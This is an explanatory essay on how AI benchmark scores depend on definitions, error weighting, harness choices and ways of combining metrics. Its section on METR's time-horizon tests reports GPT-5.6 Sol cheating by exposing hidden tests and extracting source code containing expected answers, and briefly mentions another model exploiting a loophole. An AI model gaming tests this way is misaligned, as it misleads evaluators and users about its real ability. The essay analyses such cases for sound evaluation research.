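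### How 445 benchmarks defined what they measured

The breakdown of GSM8K comes from an Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues of how carefully designers link their tests to a construct. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance and left 522. Human reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

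Twenty-nine experts coded the papers by answering a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, the tasks, the metric and the claims. Most papers had one main reviewer. A second reviewer independently coded a random sample of 46, and agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so the percentages are not accurate to the decimal places reported.

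The reviewers found a definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure in 78.2% of the papers. They classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon ("harmlessness", for example) has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. A contested definition is still much better than none, because a reader who would have defined the word differently can see that the score doesn't measure what she means by it.

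Fewer papers offered evidence of validity (53.4%) than definitions, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a lead of one or two points would recur in a second run. This weakness doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a designer could usually correct it without changing what the benchmark measures.

The review does not cover benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, which may be better or worse. It does support the conclusion that people who adopt a published benchmark as their shared metric often have not agreed on what it measures, because its designers either never defined this or chose one of several disputed definitions.

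### Faulty tests and disputed definitions

People have complained both about errors in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and about what it should have measured. Each of its problems gives a model the code for a real piece of software and a description of a fault or missing feature. The model writes a change, and automatic tests check whether it works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since flawed tests are one reason models fail a problem.

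People who want different things from a coding assistant, such as a programmer and a regulator, have the same reason to repair a test if it rejects a program that does what the problem description requires. This kind of error may also affect the ranking. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmers' solution could pass an over-strict test that rejects another model's equally good solution.

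Even if someone repaired every test, it would still be unclear whether passing them amounts to good software engineering. Two people can agree that a change to a program passes and disagree about whether it is good. Someone who will maintain the code for ten years wants it to be readable, while a shop that loses sales every hour the fault persists may want the quickest fix that works. Better tests could measure readability and how soon the fix is ready separately, but they could not establish how much each should count.

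However, some disputes about definitions are about facts rather than values. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers say what a contested term excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Factual arguments can support this exclusion, because a model that has memorised its answers is likely to do worse on new problems. Desai and colleagues point out that when designers leave a concept vague, outsiders may not know which kind of dispute they are seeing. Low agreement between two reasoning benchmarks, for example, could mean that one is a bad test or that the two rest on different but legitimate ideas of reasoning. One way to find out is to ask a critic whether she would still object if the evaluators had scored every answer accurately.

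### Thick concepts

Some words are especially hard to define without taking a position on what is worth having. Calling someone "open-minded" describes how she tends to respond to new evidence, and usually also praises her. Philosophers call such a concept thick because it both describes and evaluates. "Good" is thin by comparison, since it evaluates a thing but barely describes it.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that "intelligent" is a thick term, meaning it both describes and evaluates, and that IQ tests and AI benchmarks therefore do both too. An IQ test records which puzzles a person solved and treats solving more of them as doing better. A benchmark likewise records how AI systems behave and ranks them as more or less successful. A claim such as "this model is more intelligent" is then close to what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim,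 an empirical claim with a value judgement built into one of its terms.

Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by replacing the everyday word "intelligence" with a technical term. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman used statistics to estimate a hidden factor, known as *g*, behind this pattern. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* helps with only one of the things that intelligence researchers study. It does not determine how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, and no calculation can show that *g* is important enough to use for sorting schoolchildren.

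They identify three places where values enter a benchmark. The first is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, averages a model's scores on eight tasks to measure progress towards general language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark from Stanford, also tests whether models can detect toxic language, and its designers say they chose tasks for their social importance. No benchmark can contain every task, so designers have to decide which abilities are worth encouraging.

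Values also affect how people judge whether a test is valid. Researchers defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, which matter because people value them. Designers of AI benchmarks also have to choose what their scores should predict. For example, they must decide how much it matters whether a model that does well in American English also does well in other languages.

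The third place is path dependence, in which early choices make alternatives harder to adopt later. If a school gives more resources to pupils who score well on a test, they will probably do better later, and the test will look more accurate than it was. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think benchmarks can have a similar effect on research. Most of the tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences of text, which may have favoured transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Success on the benchmark then attracts money and researchers, and other designs fall further behind. Someone who asks which design is better may be asking which is ahead now or which would be ahead if all had received equal investment. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the facts alone do not determine which of these questions to ask.

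The argument about tasks seems to me the strongest of the three.

 

Path dependence shows that a benchmark can have effects people may regret, but it does not make today's scores less accurate. The point about thick concepts is also limited, because the praise in a word need not prevent agreement about where the word applies. Someone who thinks open-mindedness is overrated can still pick out open-minded people, and someone who sees no merit in solving puzzles can still count who solved more. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can reply that values help to draw the boundaries of the concept, since people tend to count as intelligence the abilities they think worth having. They still write that once researchers have made the background choices, only considerations that bear on truth should decide the results. This is the modest version of the claim that metrics relocate the value judgement, and it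 leaves room for metrics to settle which system is better once those choices are made.

### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, or a younger or an older person. A designer could use the players' answers as the dataset and score a system by how closely it matches the average answer. A high score would then show that the system's answers match the players', but not that the players are right. Using moral dilemmas as test cases makes this worse, because philosophers construct them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so they have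 no agreed answer.

A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare a system's answers with. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics therefore presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Some philosophers reject this view and hold that moral claims express attitudes or are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take sides, but they argue that AI researchers are not entitled to assume realism. They add that even if there are moral facts, a system in the real world will meet rare situations that no dataset covers, and it may make some of its worst mistakes in them.

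These arguments do not support the word "impossible". If moral realism is merely in dispute, the most that follows is that nobody is entitled to present a score as a measure of moral truth. The worry about rare situations applies to medical diagnosis too, where tests can be useful without covering every case. And many moral questions are not dilemmas. People with very different views about the nature of morality would agree that a system should not help someone steal a pensioner's savings, and could mark its answers the same way.

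These objections don't defeat LaCroix and Luccioni's practical proposal. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say which values they mean and whose. A hospital can test whether a system follows the hospital's confidentiality policy, since the policy determines which answers are correct. The test doesn't show whether the policy is good, just as a safety test doesn't show whether its definition of safety is good.

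### Is a definition like a unit of length?

Someone who thinks shared metrics settle which system is better may object that measurement ordinarily relies on conventions. The height of the Eiffel Tower is an objective fact even though somebody had to choose a unit of length. On this view, a definition of reasoning is also a convention, and people only need to pick one and keep to it.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that a "bench mark" was originally a groove that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring elevation. Surveyors could cut the groove higher or lower without changing which of two hills was higher, because every reading would shift by the same amount.

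The comparison holds when one score is just a rescaling of another, as with metres and feet or a fraction and a percentage. Suppose s(A) and s(B) are two systems' scores, and g is any rule that always gives a higher output for a higher input. Then g(s(A)) is greater than g(s(B)) exactly when s(A) is greater than s(B), so both scores rank the systems in the same order. If only the order matters, the choice between the scores is a convention.

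The rescaling has to apply to the final score, though. Rescaling each error before averaging can change which system ranks higher, even when it preserves which individual errors are larger. Suppose one system misreads two invoices by 5 euros each, while another reads the first correctly and misreads the second by 8 euros. The second system has the smaller mean error, 4 euros against 5. If the designer squares each error before averaging, so that large mistakes count for more, the first system has the smaller mean, 25 against 32.

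The comparison with units fails more seriously when two definitions pick out different qualities. VanderWeele (2020) argues in *Constructed measures and causal inference* that the reality behind a psychological or social construct generally has several parts, each with its own causes and effects. If reasoning is like this, a definition that stresses planning and one that stresses spotting contradictions measure different qualities, rather than one quality on two scales. Height and floor area differ in the same way as measures of a building's size. A city could adopt height by convention, and everyone could then agree on which building was "bigger", but a tenant who needs space for two hundred desks would still need to know the floor area.

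People could likewise agree to use "reasoning" to mean a model's score on GSM8K. Which of two models reasons better would then be a question of fact, and the agreement would help researchers compare results from different years. But a law firm that reads "best at reasoning" is likely to expect help with contracts, and the convention doesn't justify that expectation. The firm can test which definition of reasoning best predicts good work on contracts, and a mathematician can do the same for proofs. If they arrive at different definitions and different rankings, neither has made a mistake, and there may be no formula that converts one ranking into the other.

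## Turning test runs into a score

Two law firms may agree on what good contract work is and test the same systems on the same contracts, but each still has to turn its record of what the systems did on each task into a score. The score depends on how the firm counts different mistakes and what it does with runs that are hard to classify.

### The price of a miss

Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to pick out patients who need further tests. The clinic tries two systems on 1,000 old scans, of which 100 show a tumour (the positive cases) and 900 do not (the negative cases). A miss is a tumour the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a healthy patient it flags.

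| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 100 positive cases | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 900 negative cases | 180 | 45 |
| All errors | 185 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 94.0% |

B wins easily on accuracy, which counts every error equally. The clinic probably does not weigh them equally, since a false alarm means a second scan and some days of worry, while a miss can be fatal.

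Let m be the harm from one miss and f the harm from one false alarm, in any common unit. A's errors then cost 5m + 180f and B's cost 15m + 45f, so A is the better choice when

5m + 180f < 15m + 45f

System A has 5 misses and 180 false alarms, while B has 15 misses and 45 false alarms. Choosing A over B avoids 10 misses but adds 135 false alarms, or 13.5 for each miss avoided, so A is better only if a miss is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, A's errors are as bad as 280 false alarms and B's are as bad as 345. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the totals are 230 for A and 195 for B.

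Other common metrics give misses a different weight relative to false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a system gets right. Because the clinic has nine times as many negative cases as positive ones, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as nine false alarms do. That is below the 13.5 at which the two systems would tie, so B still wins, by 90.0% to 87.5%. Recall, the share of tumours that a system finds, does not count false alarms. A wins on recall by 95% to 85%, but a system that flagged every patient would beat them both.

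Choosing a system doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A doctor who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad and a patients' group that thinks it is 200 times as bad will both choose A. They would disagree only if one put the ratio above 13.5 and the other put it below.

The break-even point, the number of false alarms one missed tumour must count for to make the systems tie, also depends on how common tumours are, which is a matter of fact. Suppose the clinic starts screening the general public, where one person in a hundred has a tumour, and each system's error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 people, A now finds 10 more tumours than B but raises 1,485 more false alarms, so the break-even point rises to 148.5. The doctor should switch to B, although her view of how bad a miss is has not changed. People who agree about what matters can therefore still choose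 the wrong system if their test set has an unrealistic share of positive cases.

### The area under the ROC curve

A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. Many classifiers score each case and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. A clinic that can move the threshold will want to compare models across all their settings. The usual tool is the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases flagged as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

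The AUC seems to spare researchers from putting a price on a miss. The statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that it hides the price instead, and that the hidden price differs between classifiers. He assumes that users know how bad each error is for them and choose the threshold that minimises their total cost. Provided the ROC curve has no dents, each threshold is the best one for some price. Now pick a case at random, put the threshold at its score, suppose that the user's price is the one for which this threshold is best, and work out the cost. If one miss and one false alarm together cost 1, the average over all the cases is

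average cost = 2 × π₀ × π₁ × (1 − AUC)

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of negative and positive cases. A higher AUC therefore means a lower average cost, but the average runs over whatever prices the classifier's own scores happen to imply. One classifier's AUC might mostly reflect how it would serve people who think a miss slightly worse than a false alarm, and another's how it would serve people who think it fifty times worse. Yet how bad a miss is depends on the patients, and they are the same whichever software the clinic is testing.

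Hand proposed the H-measure, which averages over different judgements of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and weights those judgements the same way for every classifier. His default gives most weight to numbers near one. This removes the inconsistency, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and a clinic that considers one miss as bad as twenty false alarms might do better with different ones.

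Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users pick the best threshold for the relative weight they give the two kinds of error. Flach and colleagues also set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, but they draw the error weight separately, from a uniform distribution that is the same for every classifier. The expected loss still falls linearly as the AUC rises, so the AUC can be a consistent measure without Hand's assumption. For evaluators who want to keep that assumption, they recommend the area under the cost curve instead.

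Both derivations work, but they assume different kinds of user. A clinic that has worked out how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, and sets its threshold accordingly, is like Hand's user. A clinic that can follow up only 200 patients, and flags that many however serious a miss is, is closer to the user in the reply. If a clinic knows the relative seriousness of the two errors, it needs neither average, because it can compare the lowest expected loss each model achieves at that ratio. Averages over many ratios are mainly useful to benchmark designers, who do not know who will rely on the result.

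### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid value judgements when they draw conclusions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they cannot if accepting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never proves an empirical hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

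Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. Scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. Suppose a system puts a patient's chance of having a tumour at 4%. The odds are 24 to 1 against, so a clinic should follow up if it thinks a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Clinics that weigh these errors differently can use the same estimate and make different decisions.

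Rudner had anticipated this argument. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey could answer that being 4% confident of something is different from accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. This is plausible for a person's state of mind but less convincing for a published figure, because somebody had to choose a statistical model, stop collecting data and print a number that others will act on.

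In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the argument to the data themselves. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of rat liver, and other experts who later examined the same slides got different counts. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out may expose people to a poison. Douglas argues that even someone who only wants to report the data has to consider which mistake would be worse.

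### Publishing the full error table

Jeffrey's proposal suggests a simple solution for evaluators of AI systems, which is to publish the full table of errors and let readers decide how much each kind of error matters. This works well in the clinic's case. Anyone with the counts can work out the 13.5 threshold and see whether their own weighting falls above or below it, and two people who weigh the errors differently have no reason to dispute the table. A user can also adjust the counts if tumours are rarer among her patients than in the test.

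The table still counts all misses equally, although missing a fast-growing tumour is worse than missing one that might never cause harm. Evaluators can deal with this by publishing the result for every scan, but somebody still has to decide which scans show a tumour, and Douglas's point applies to that decision. Suppose A found ten tumours that B missed, and eight of them are borderline growths. If a second group of experts calls those eight harmless, A has 5 misses and 188 false alarms, and B has 7 misses and 45 false alarms. Choosing A now avoids only 2 misses and adds 143 false alarms, so the number of extra false alarms per avoided miss rises from 13.5 to 71.5. A doctor willing to accept twenty false alarms to avoid one miss would switch from A to B, even though neither system's answers have changed.

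The evaluators could list the eight scans as doubtful and publish both totals. Anyone whose price is below 13.5 or above 71.5 can then ignore the dispute. For everyone else, following the patients for some years might help, because it could show which growths were harmful. An evaluator who has to report before then cannot avoid inductive risk entirely, but she can show other people where it arises and let them redo the calculation.

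### Runs in which the system cheated

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, faced this problem in June 2026. Its main metric is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, but is a poor guide to how long the model can work alone, because models usually finish much faster than people do.

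When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but this time it published what would happen under two other rules as well:

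| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

For comparison, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* cites METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* used METR's standard rule and put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. By the point estimates, either of the other rules would put Sol ahead of Mythos.

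But METR warns that none of Sol's three figures is a robust measurement. Sixteen hours is well inside the interval for the standard rule, so Sol might be ahead even on that rule. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. The case shows that the treatment of cheating can reverse the order of two estimates, but the estimates are too unreliable to show which model is ahead under any of the rules.

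The right rule depends on what someone wants to know. A programmer who asks for working software has no use for a program that passes its tests because the model found the answers, so for her the attempt is a failure. The choice is harder for a researcher who wants to know what Sol can do, because marking the attempts as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the attempts leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and may overstate Sol's ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. This part of the dispute is factual, and METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

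Counting the attempts as successes makes most sense for someone worried about models that get round restrictions. (How much of that ability is acceptable is a safety question.) Even for her, 270 hours would be a poor measure, because it is based on how long humans take to do the task as intended, not how long they take to find a way to cheat.

METR also has to decide which runs involved cheating. Language models, keyword searches and some manual checking flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then make the final decision. The reviewers are in much the same position as Douglas's pathologists, since they will fail some clever but legitimate solutions if they are strict and give credit for exploits if they are lenient. Careful reviewers could disagree, for example, about the run in which Opus 4.5 found the flight-booking loophole. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task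 instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

Some of METR's other judgement calls matter less for a ranking. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher (METR, 2026). Switching to the ordinary mean would leave the order of the models unchanged if it lengthened every task by the same proportion. In practice the proportion varies between tasks, but there is no obvious reason why this variation should favour one model. A rule about cheating, by contrast, affects Sol far more than a model that rarely cheats.

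METR still reached a conclusion about Sol without choosing among the three figures. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

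### How often a system has to succeed

A time horizon also depends on the success level. METR reports horizons at 50% and at 80%. If the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, we can write the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)ᵇ = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a b of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. A second model, with a 50% horizon of three hours and a b of 1, has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, so it is behind the first at 50% but ahead at 80%.

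Something like this may have happened in 2025. A LessWrong user's summary of METR's results, in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the 50% level and 25 minutes at 80%. Among the earlier models, xAI's Grok 4 was ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 shared the previous record of 20 minutes with Claude 4 Opus, so Grok 4 was behind it. These gaps are small compared with METR's margins of error, which METR says have historically been roughly a factor of two in each direction, so the change of order could easily be due to chance.

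The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, thinks the 50% level is arbitrary. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Mythos, he objected that a graph of what models can do half the time does not address reliability, which he considers their main problem. He added that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if people demanded 80% success, and more if they demanded 95%.

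METR agrees that no one can tell from a 50% horizon which tasks to hand over, and notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because it can't measure one. That would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. So there is a good technical reason to use 50%, and it may work well for tracking progress, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. But a firm that needs 98% and buys the model with the longest 50% horizon is like Chang's concertgoer, who could not tell which evening would be more enjoyable and chose the more novel one.

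The 80% figure has its own defect. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect the curve's shape on easy ones. If a model gets better at tasks it used to fail four times out of five, its 80% horizon can go down. A model could therefore improve on some tasks, get worse on none, and fall in the ranking. Nobody wants this, and METR would prefer a more flexible curve if it had enough tasks to fit one.

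A model with a success rate of one half can also be more useful to some people than to others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who has learned which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those, but it is much less useful to someone who can't tell in advance and can't easily check the result.

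### One harness for everyone, or each model's own

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same set of games with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model only its own notes to rely on. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

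OpenAI argued for the other kind of harness in July, before Astra's release, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and runs them that way in its own products. When it turned these two settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the settings customers use.

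OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). TNW noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On this benchmark, the harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did.

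Testing every model under the same conditions can still favour some of them. The Standard harness probably lowers scores more for models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning than for models trained to keep good notes. The Provider Adapter avoids this, but its scores also reflect each company's engineering, and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, with labels, so that readers can use the one that fits their purpose, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted scientists to do.

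Both of Astra's scores were the best anyone had achieved, so the choice did not affect which model came first, but it does affect how much room for improvement people see. OpenAI gives 99.9% on its launch page and describes the benchmark as saturated, whereas a score of 62.7% leaves more than a third of the available score still to be gained.

Both numbers also depend on how ARC Prize penalizes mistakes. It scores a system on whether it finishes and on how many actions it uses compared with the median person who completed the same level. ARC Prize reasons that a score for finishing alone would not show how much trial and error a system needed to learn the game. Under this rule, "humans can solve 100% of the environments" does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7%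 on the Standard harness may therefore beat an ordinary player's score on ARC Prize's own metric, although the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games. Someone who compared Astra's score with the 100% would probably conclude that the ordinary player still does better.

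## Combining several scores into one ranking

Once a firm has chosen its tests and decided how to score them, it usually has several numbers for each system. If one system is more accurate and another is faster, the firm still has to decide how to weigh speed against accuracy. The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar problem in "Objectivity, Value Judgment and Theory Choice", a 1977 essay about how scientists choose between rival theories.

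### Shared criteria, different weights

Kuhn thought that scientists share five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists who accept all five can still rationally choose different theories, because one may care more about simplicity and the other more about accuracy. He concluded that choosing a theory unavoidably involves value judgements.

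The criteria can also be ambiguous. Copernicus's astronomy used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much calculation, so it is unclear which theory was simpler. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) points out that people can remove this ambiguity by splitting simplicity into two criteria, economy of mathematics and ease of calculation, but they then have six criteria to weigh instead of five.

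Kuhn thought a scientist would be mistaken to prefer a theory that does worse than its rival on all five criteria. But he claimed that many ways of combining the criteria avoid this mistake, and that there is no neutral way to choose among them. This is the relocation claim applied to a set of metrics, since people can agree on every score and still disagree about the overall ranking.

Sometimes the facts determine the weights. Okasha mentions McMullin's view that accuracy is an end in itself and that the other criteria matter only as signs of it. If that is right, the weight simplicity deserves is a factual question about how well simple theories predict. An agreed purpose can also determine the weights, as it could determine the bookkeeper's metric. Kuhn's argument is more persuasive when people care about two qualities for their own sake, or when different people bear the costs, as the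 bookkeeper and her supplier do.

### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable ways to combine criteria. A theorem from economics suggests that there may be none. Kenneth Arrow studied how a society could turn its members' rankings of several options into one ranking for everybody. In 1951 he proposed four conditions that any reasonable rule should meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
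- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks x above y, the overall ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone puts z.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the overall order.

The overall ranking may contain ties, but it has to cover every option and be transitive. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

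Okasha showed that choosing a theory has the same structure as an election, with criteria in place of voters and theories in place of candidates. The criterion of simplicity, for example, gives a ranking from the simplest theory to the least simple. He argued that the four conditions are about as reasonable here as they are in elections. For instance, whether Copernicus's theory ranks above Ptolemy's should not depend on how either compares with a third theory.

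An empiricist might give up non-dictatorship and rank theories by how well they fit the data, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain random errors, so the theory with the closest fit may partly be fitting the errors. A buyer of AI systems could likewise rank them by accuracy and use price only to break ties. Her ranking would be coherent, but she would choose a system that cost ten times as much as another if it got one more answer in a thousand right.

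If all four conditions are reasonable, Arrow's theorem seems to leave scientists without a defensible ranking. That is worse than the situation Kuhn described, in which two scientists who weigh the criteria differently can both have a defensible ranking.

### A cycle and a reversal on one benchmark

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the metrics of an AI benchmark as voters. Most of its data come from HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each of 23 language models, HELM recorded accuracy, time taken and output length in bytes. The models are old, but the same problems can arise with newer ones.

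Three of the models had these results on the subject Formal Logic:

| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Suppose each metric has one vote and the majority decides each pair. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 because it is more accurate and its answers are shorter. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 because it is more accurate and faster. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is faster and its answers are shorter. Each metric ranks the three models consistently, but the majority results form a cycle, so there is no best model. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They were looking for cycles, and there are more than 1,500 ways to choose three of the models, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

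Ranking models by their average place cannot produce a cycle, but adding one model can change the order of the others. On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others and finished last overall. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

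Llama-2's speed helps to explain this. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it pushed Claude 3 Opus down one place in the time ranking and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Losing one place on one of three metrics adds a third of a place to a model's average, which can be enough to reverse the order of two nearly level models. This violates Arrow's independence condition. A firm choosing between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 would have seen them ranked differently depending on whether the leaderboard included a model it did not intend to buy. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. They also note that mean win rate, a common leaderboard rule, always gives the same ranking as average place.

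Zhang and Hardt also applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in 2024, with tasks instead of metrics as the voters. According to Gordienko and colleagues, they found a trade-off between diversity and stability. An extreme case shows why one might expect this. If every task ranks the models in the same order, adding a model cannot reverse the order of any two others, but a single task would give the same ranking as all of them together. If the tasks disagree, each can affect the ranking, but the order of two models may then depend on which others are included. A designer who combines ranks therefore has some reason to expect a less stable ranking if she covers many different abilities.

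### When the metrics mostly agree

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. The philosopher Michael Morreau argues that this requirement is too strict for choosing between theories, because some criteria are "rigid". Copernicus's theory would have fitted the data less well if the planets had moved differently, but it could not have been less simple without being a different theory. A rule doesn't have to handle combinations of rankings that could never arise, so Morreau concludes that the theorem doesn't threaten Kuhn's account of theory choice.

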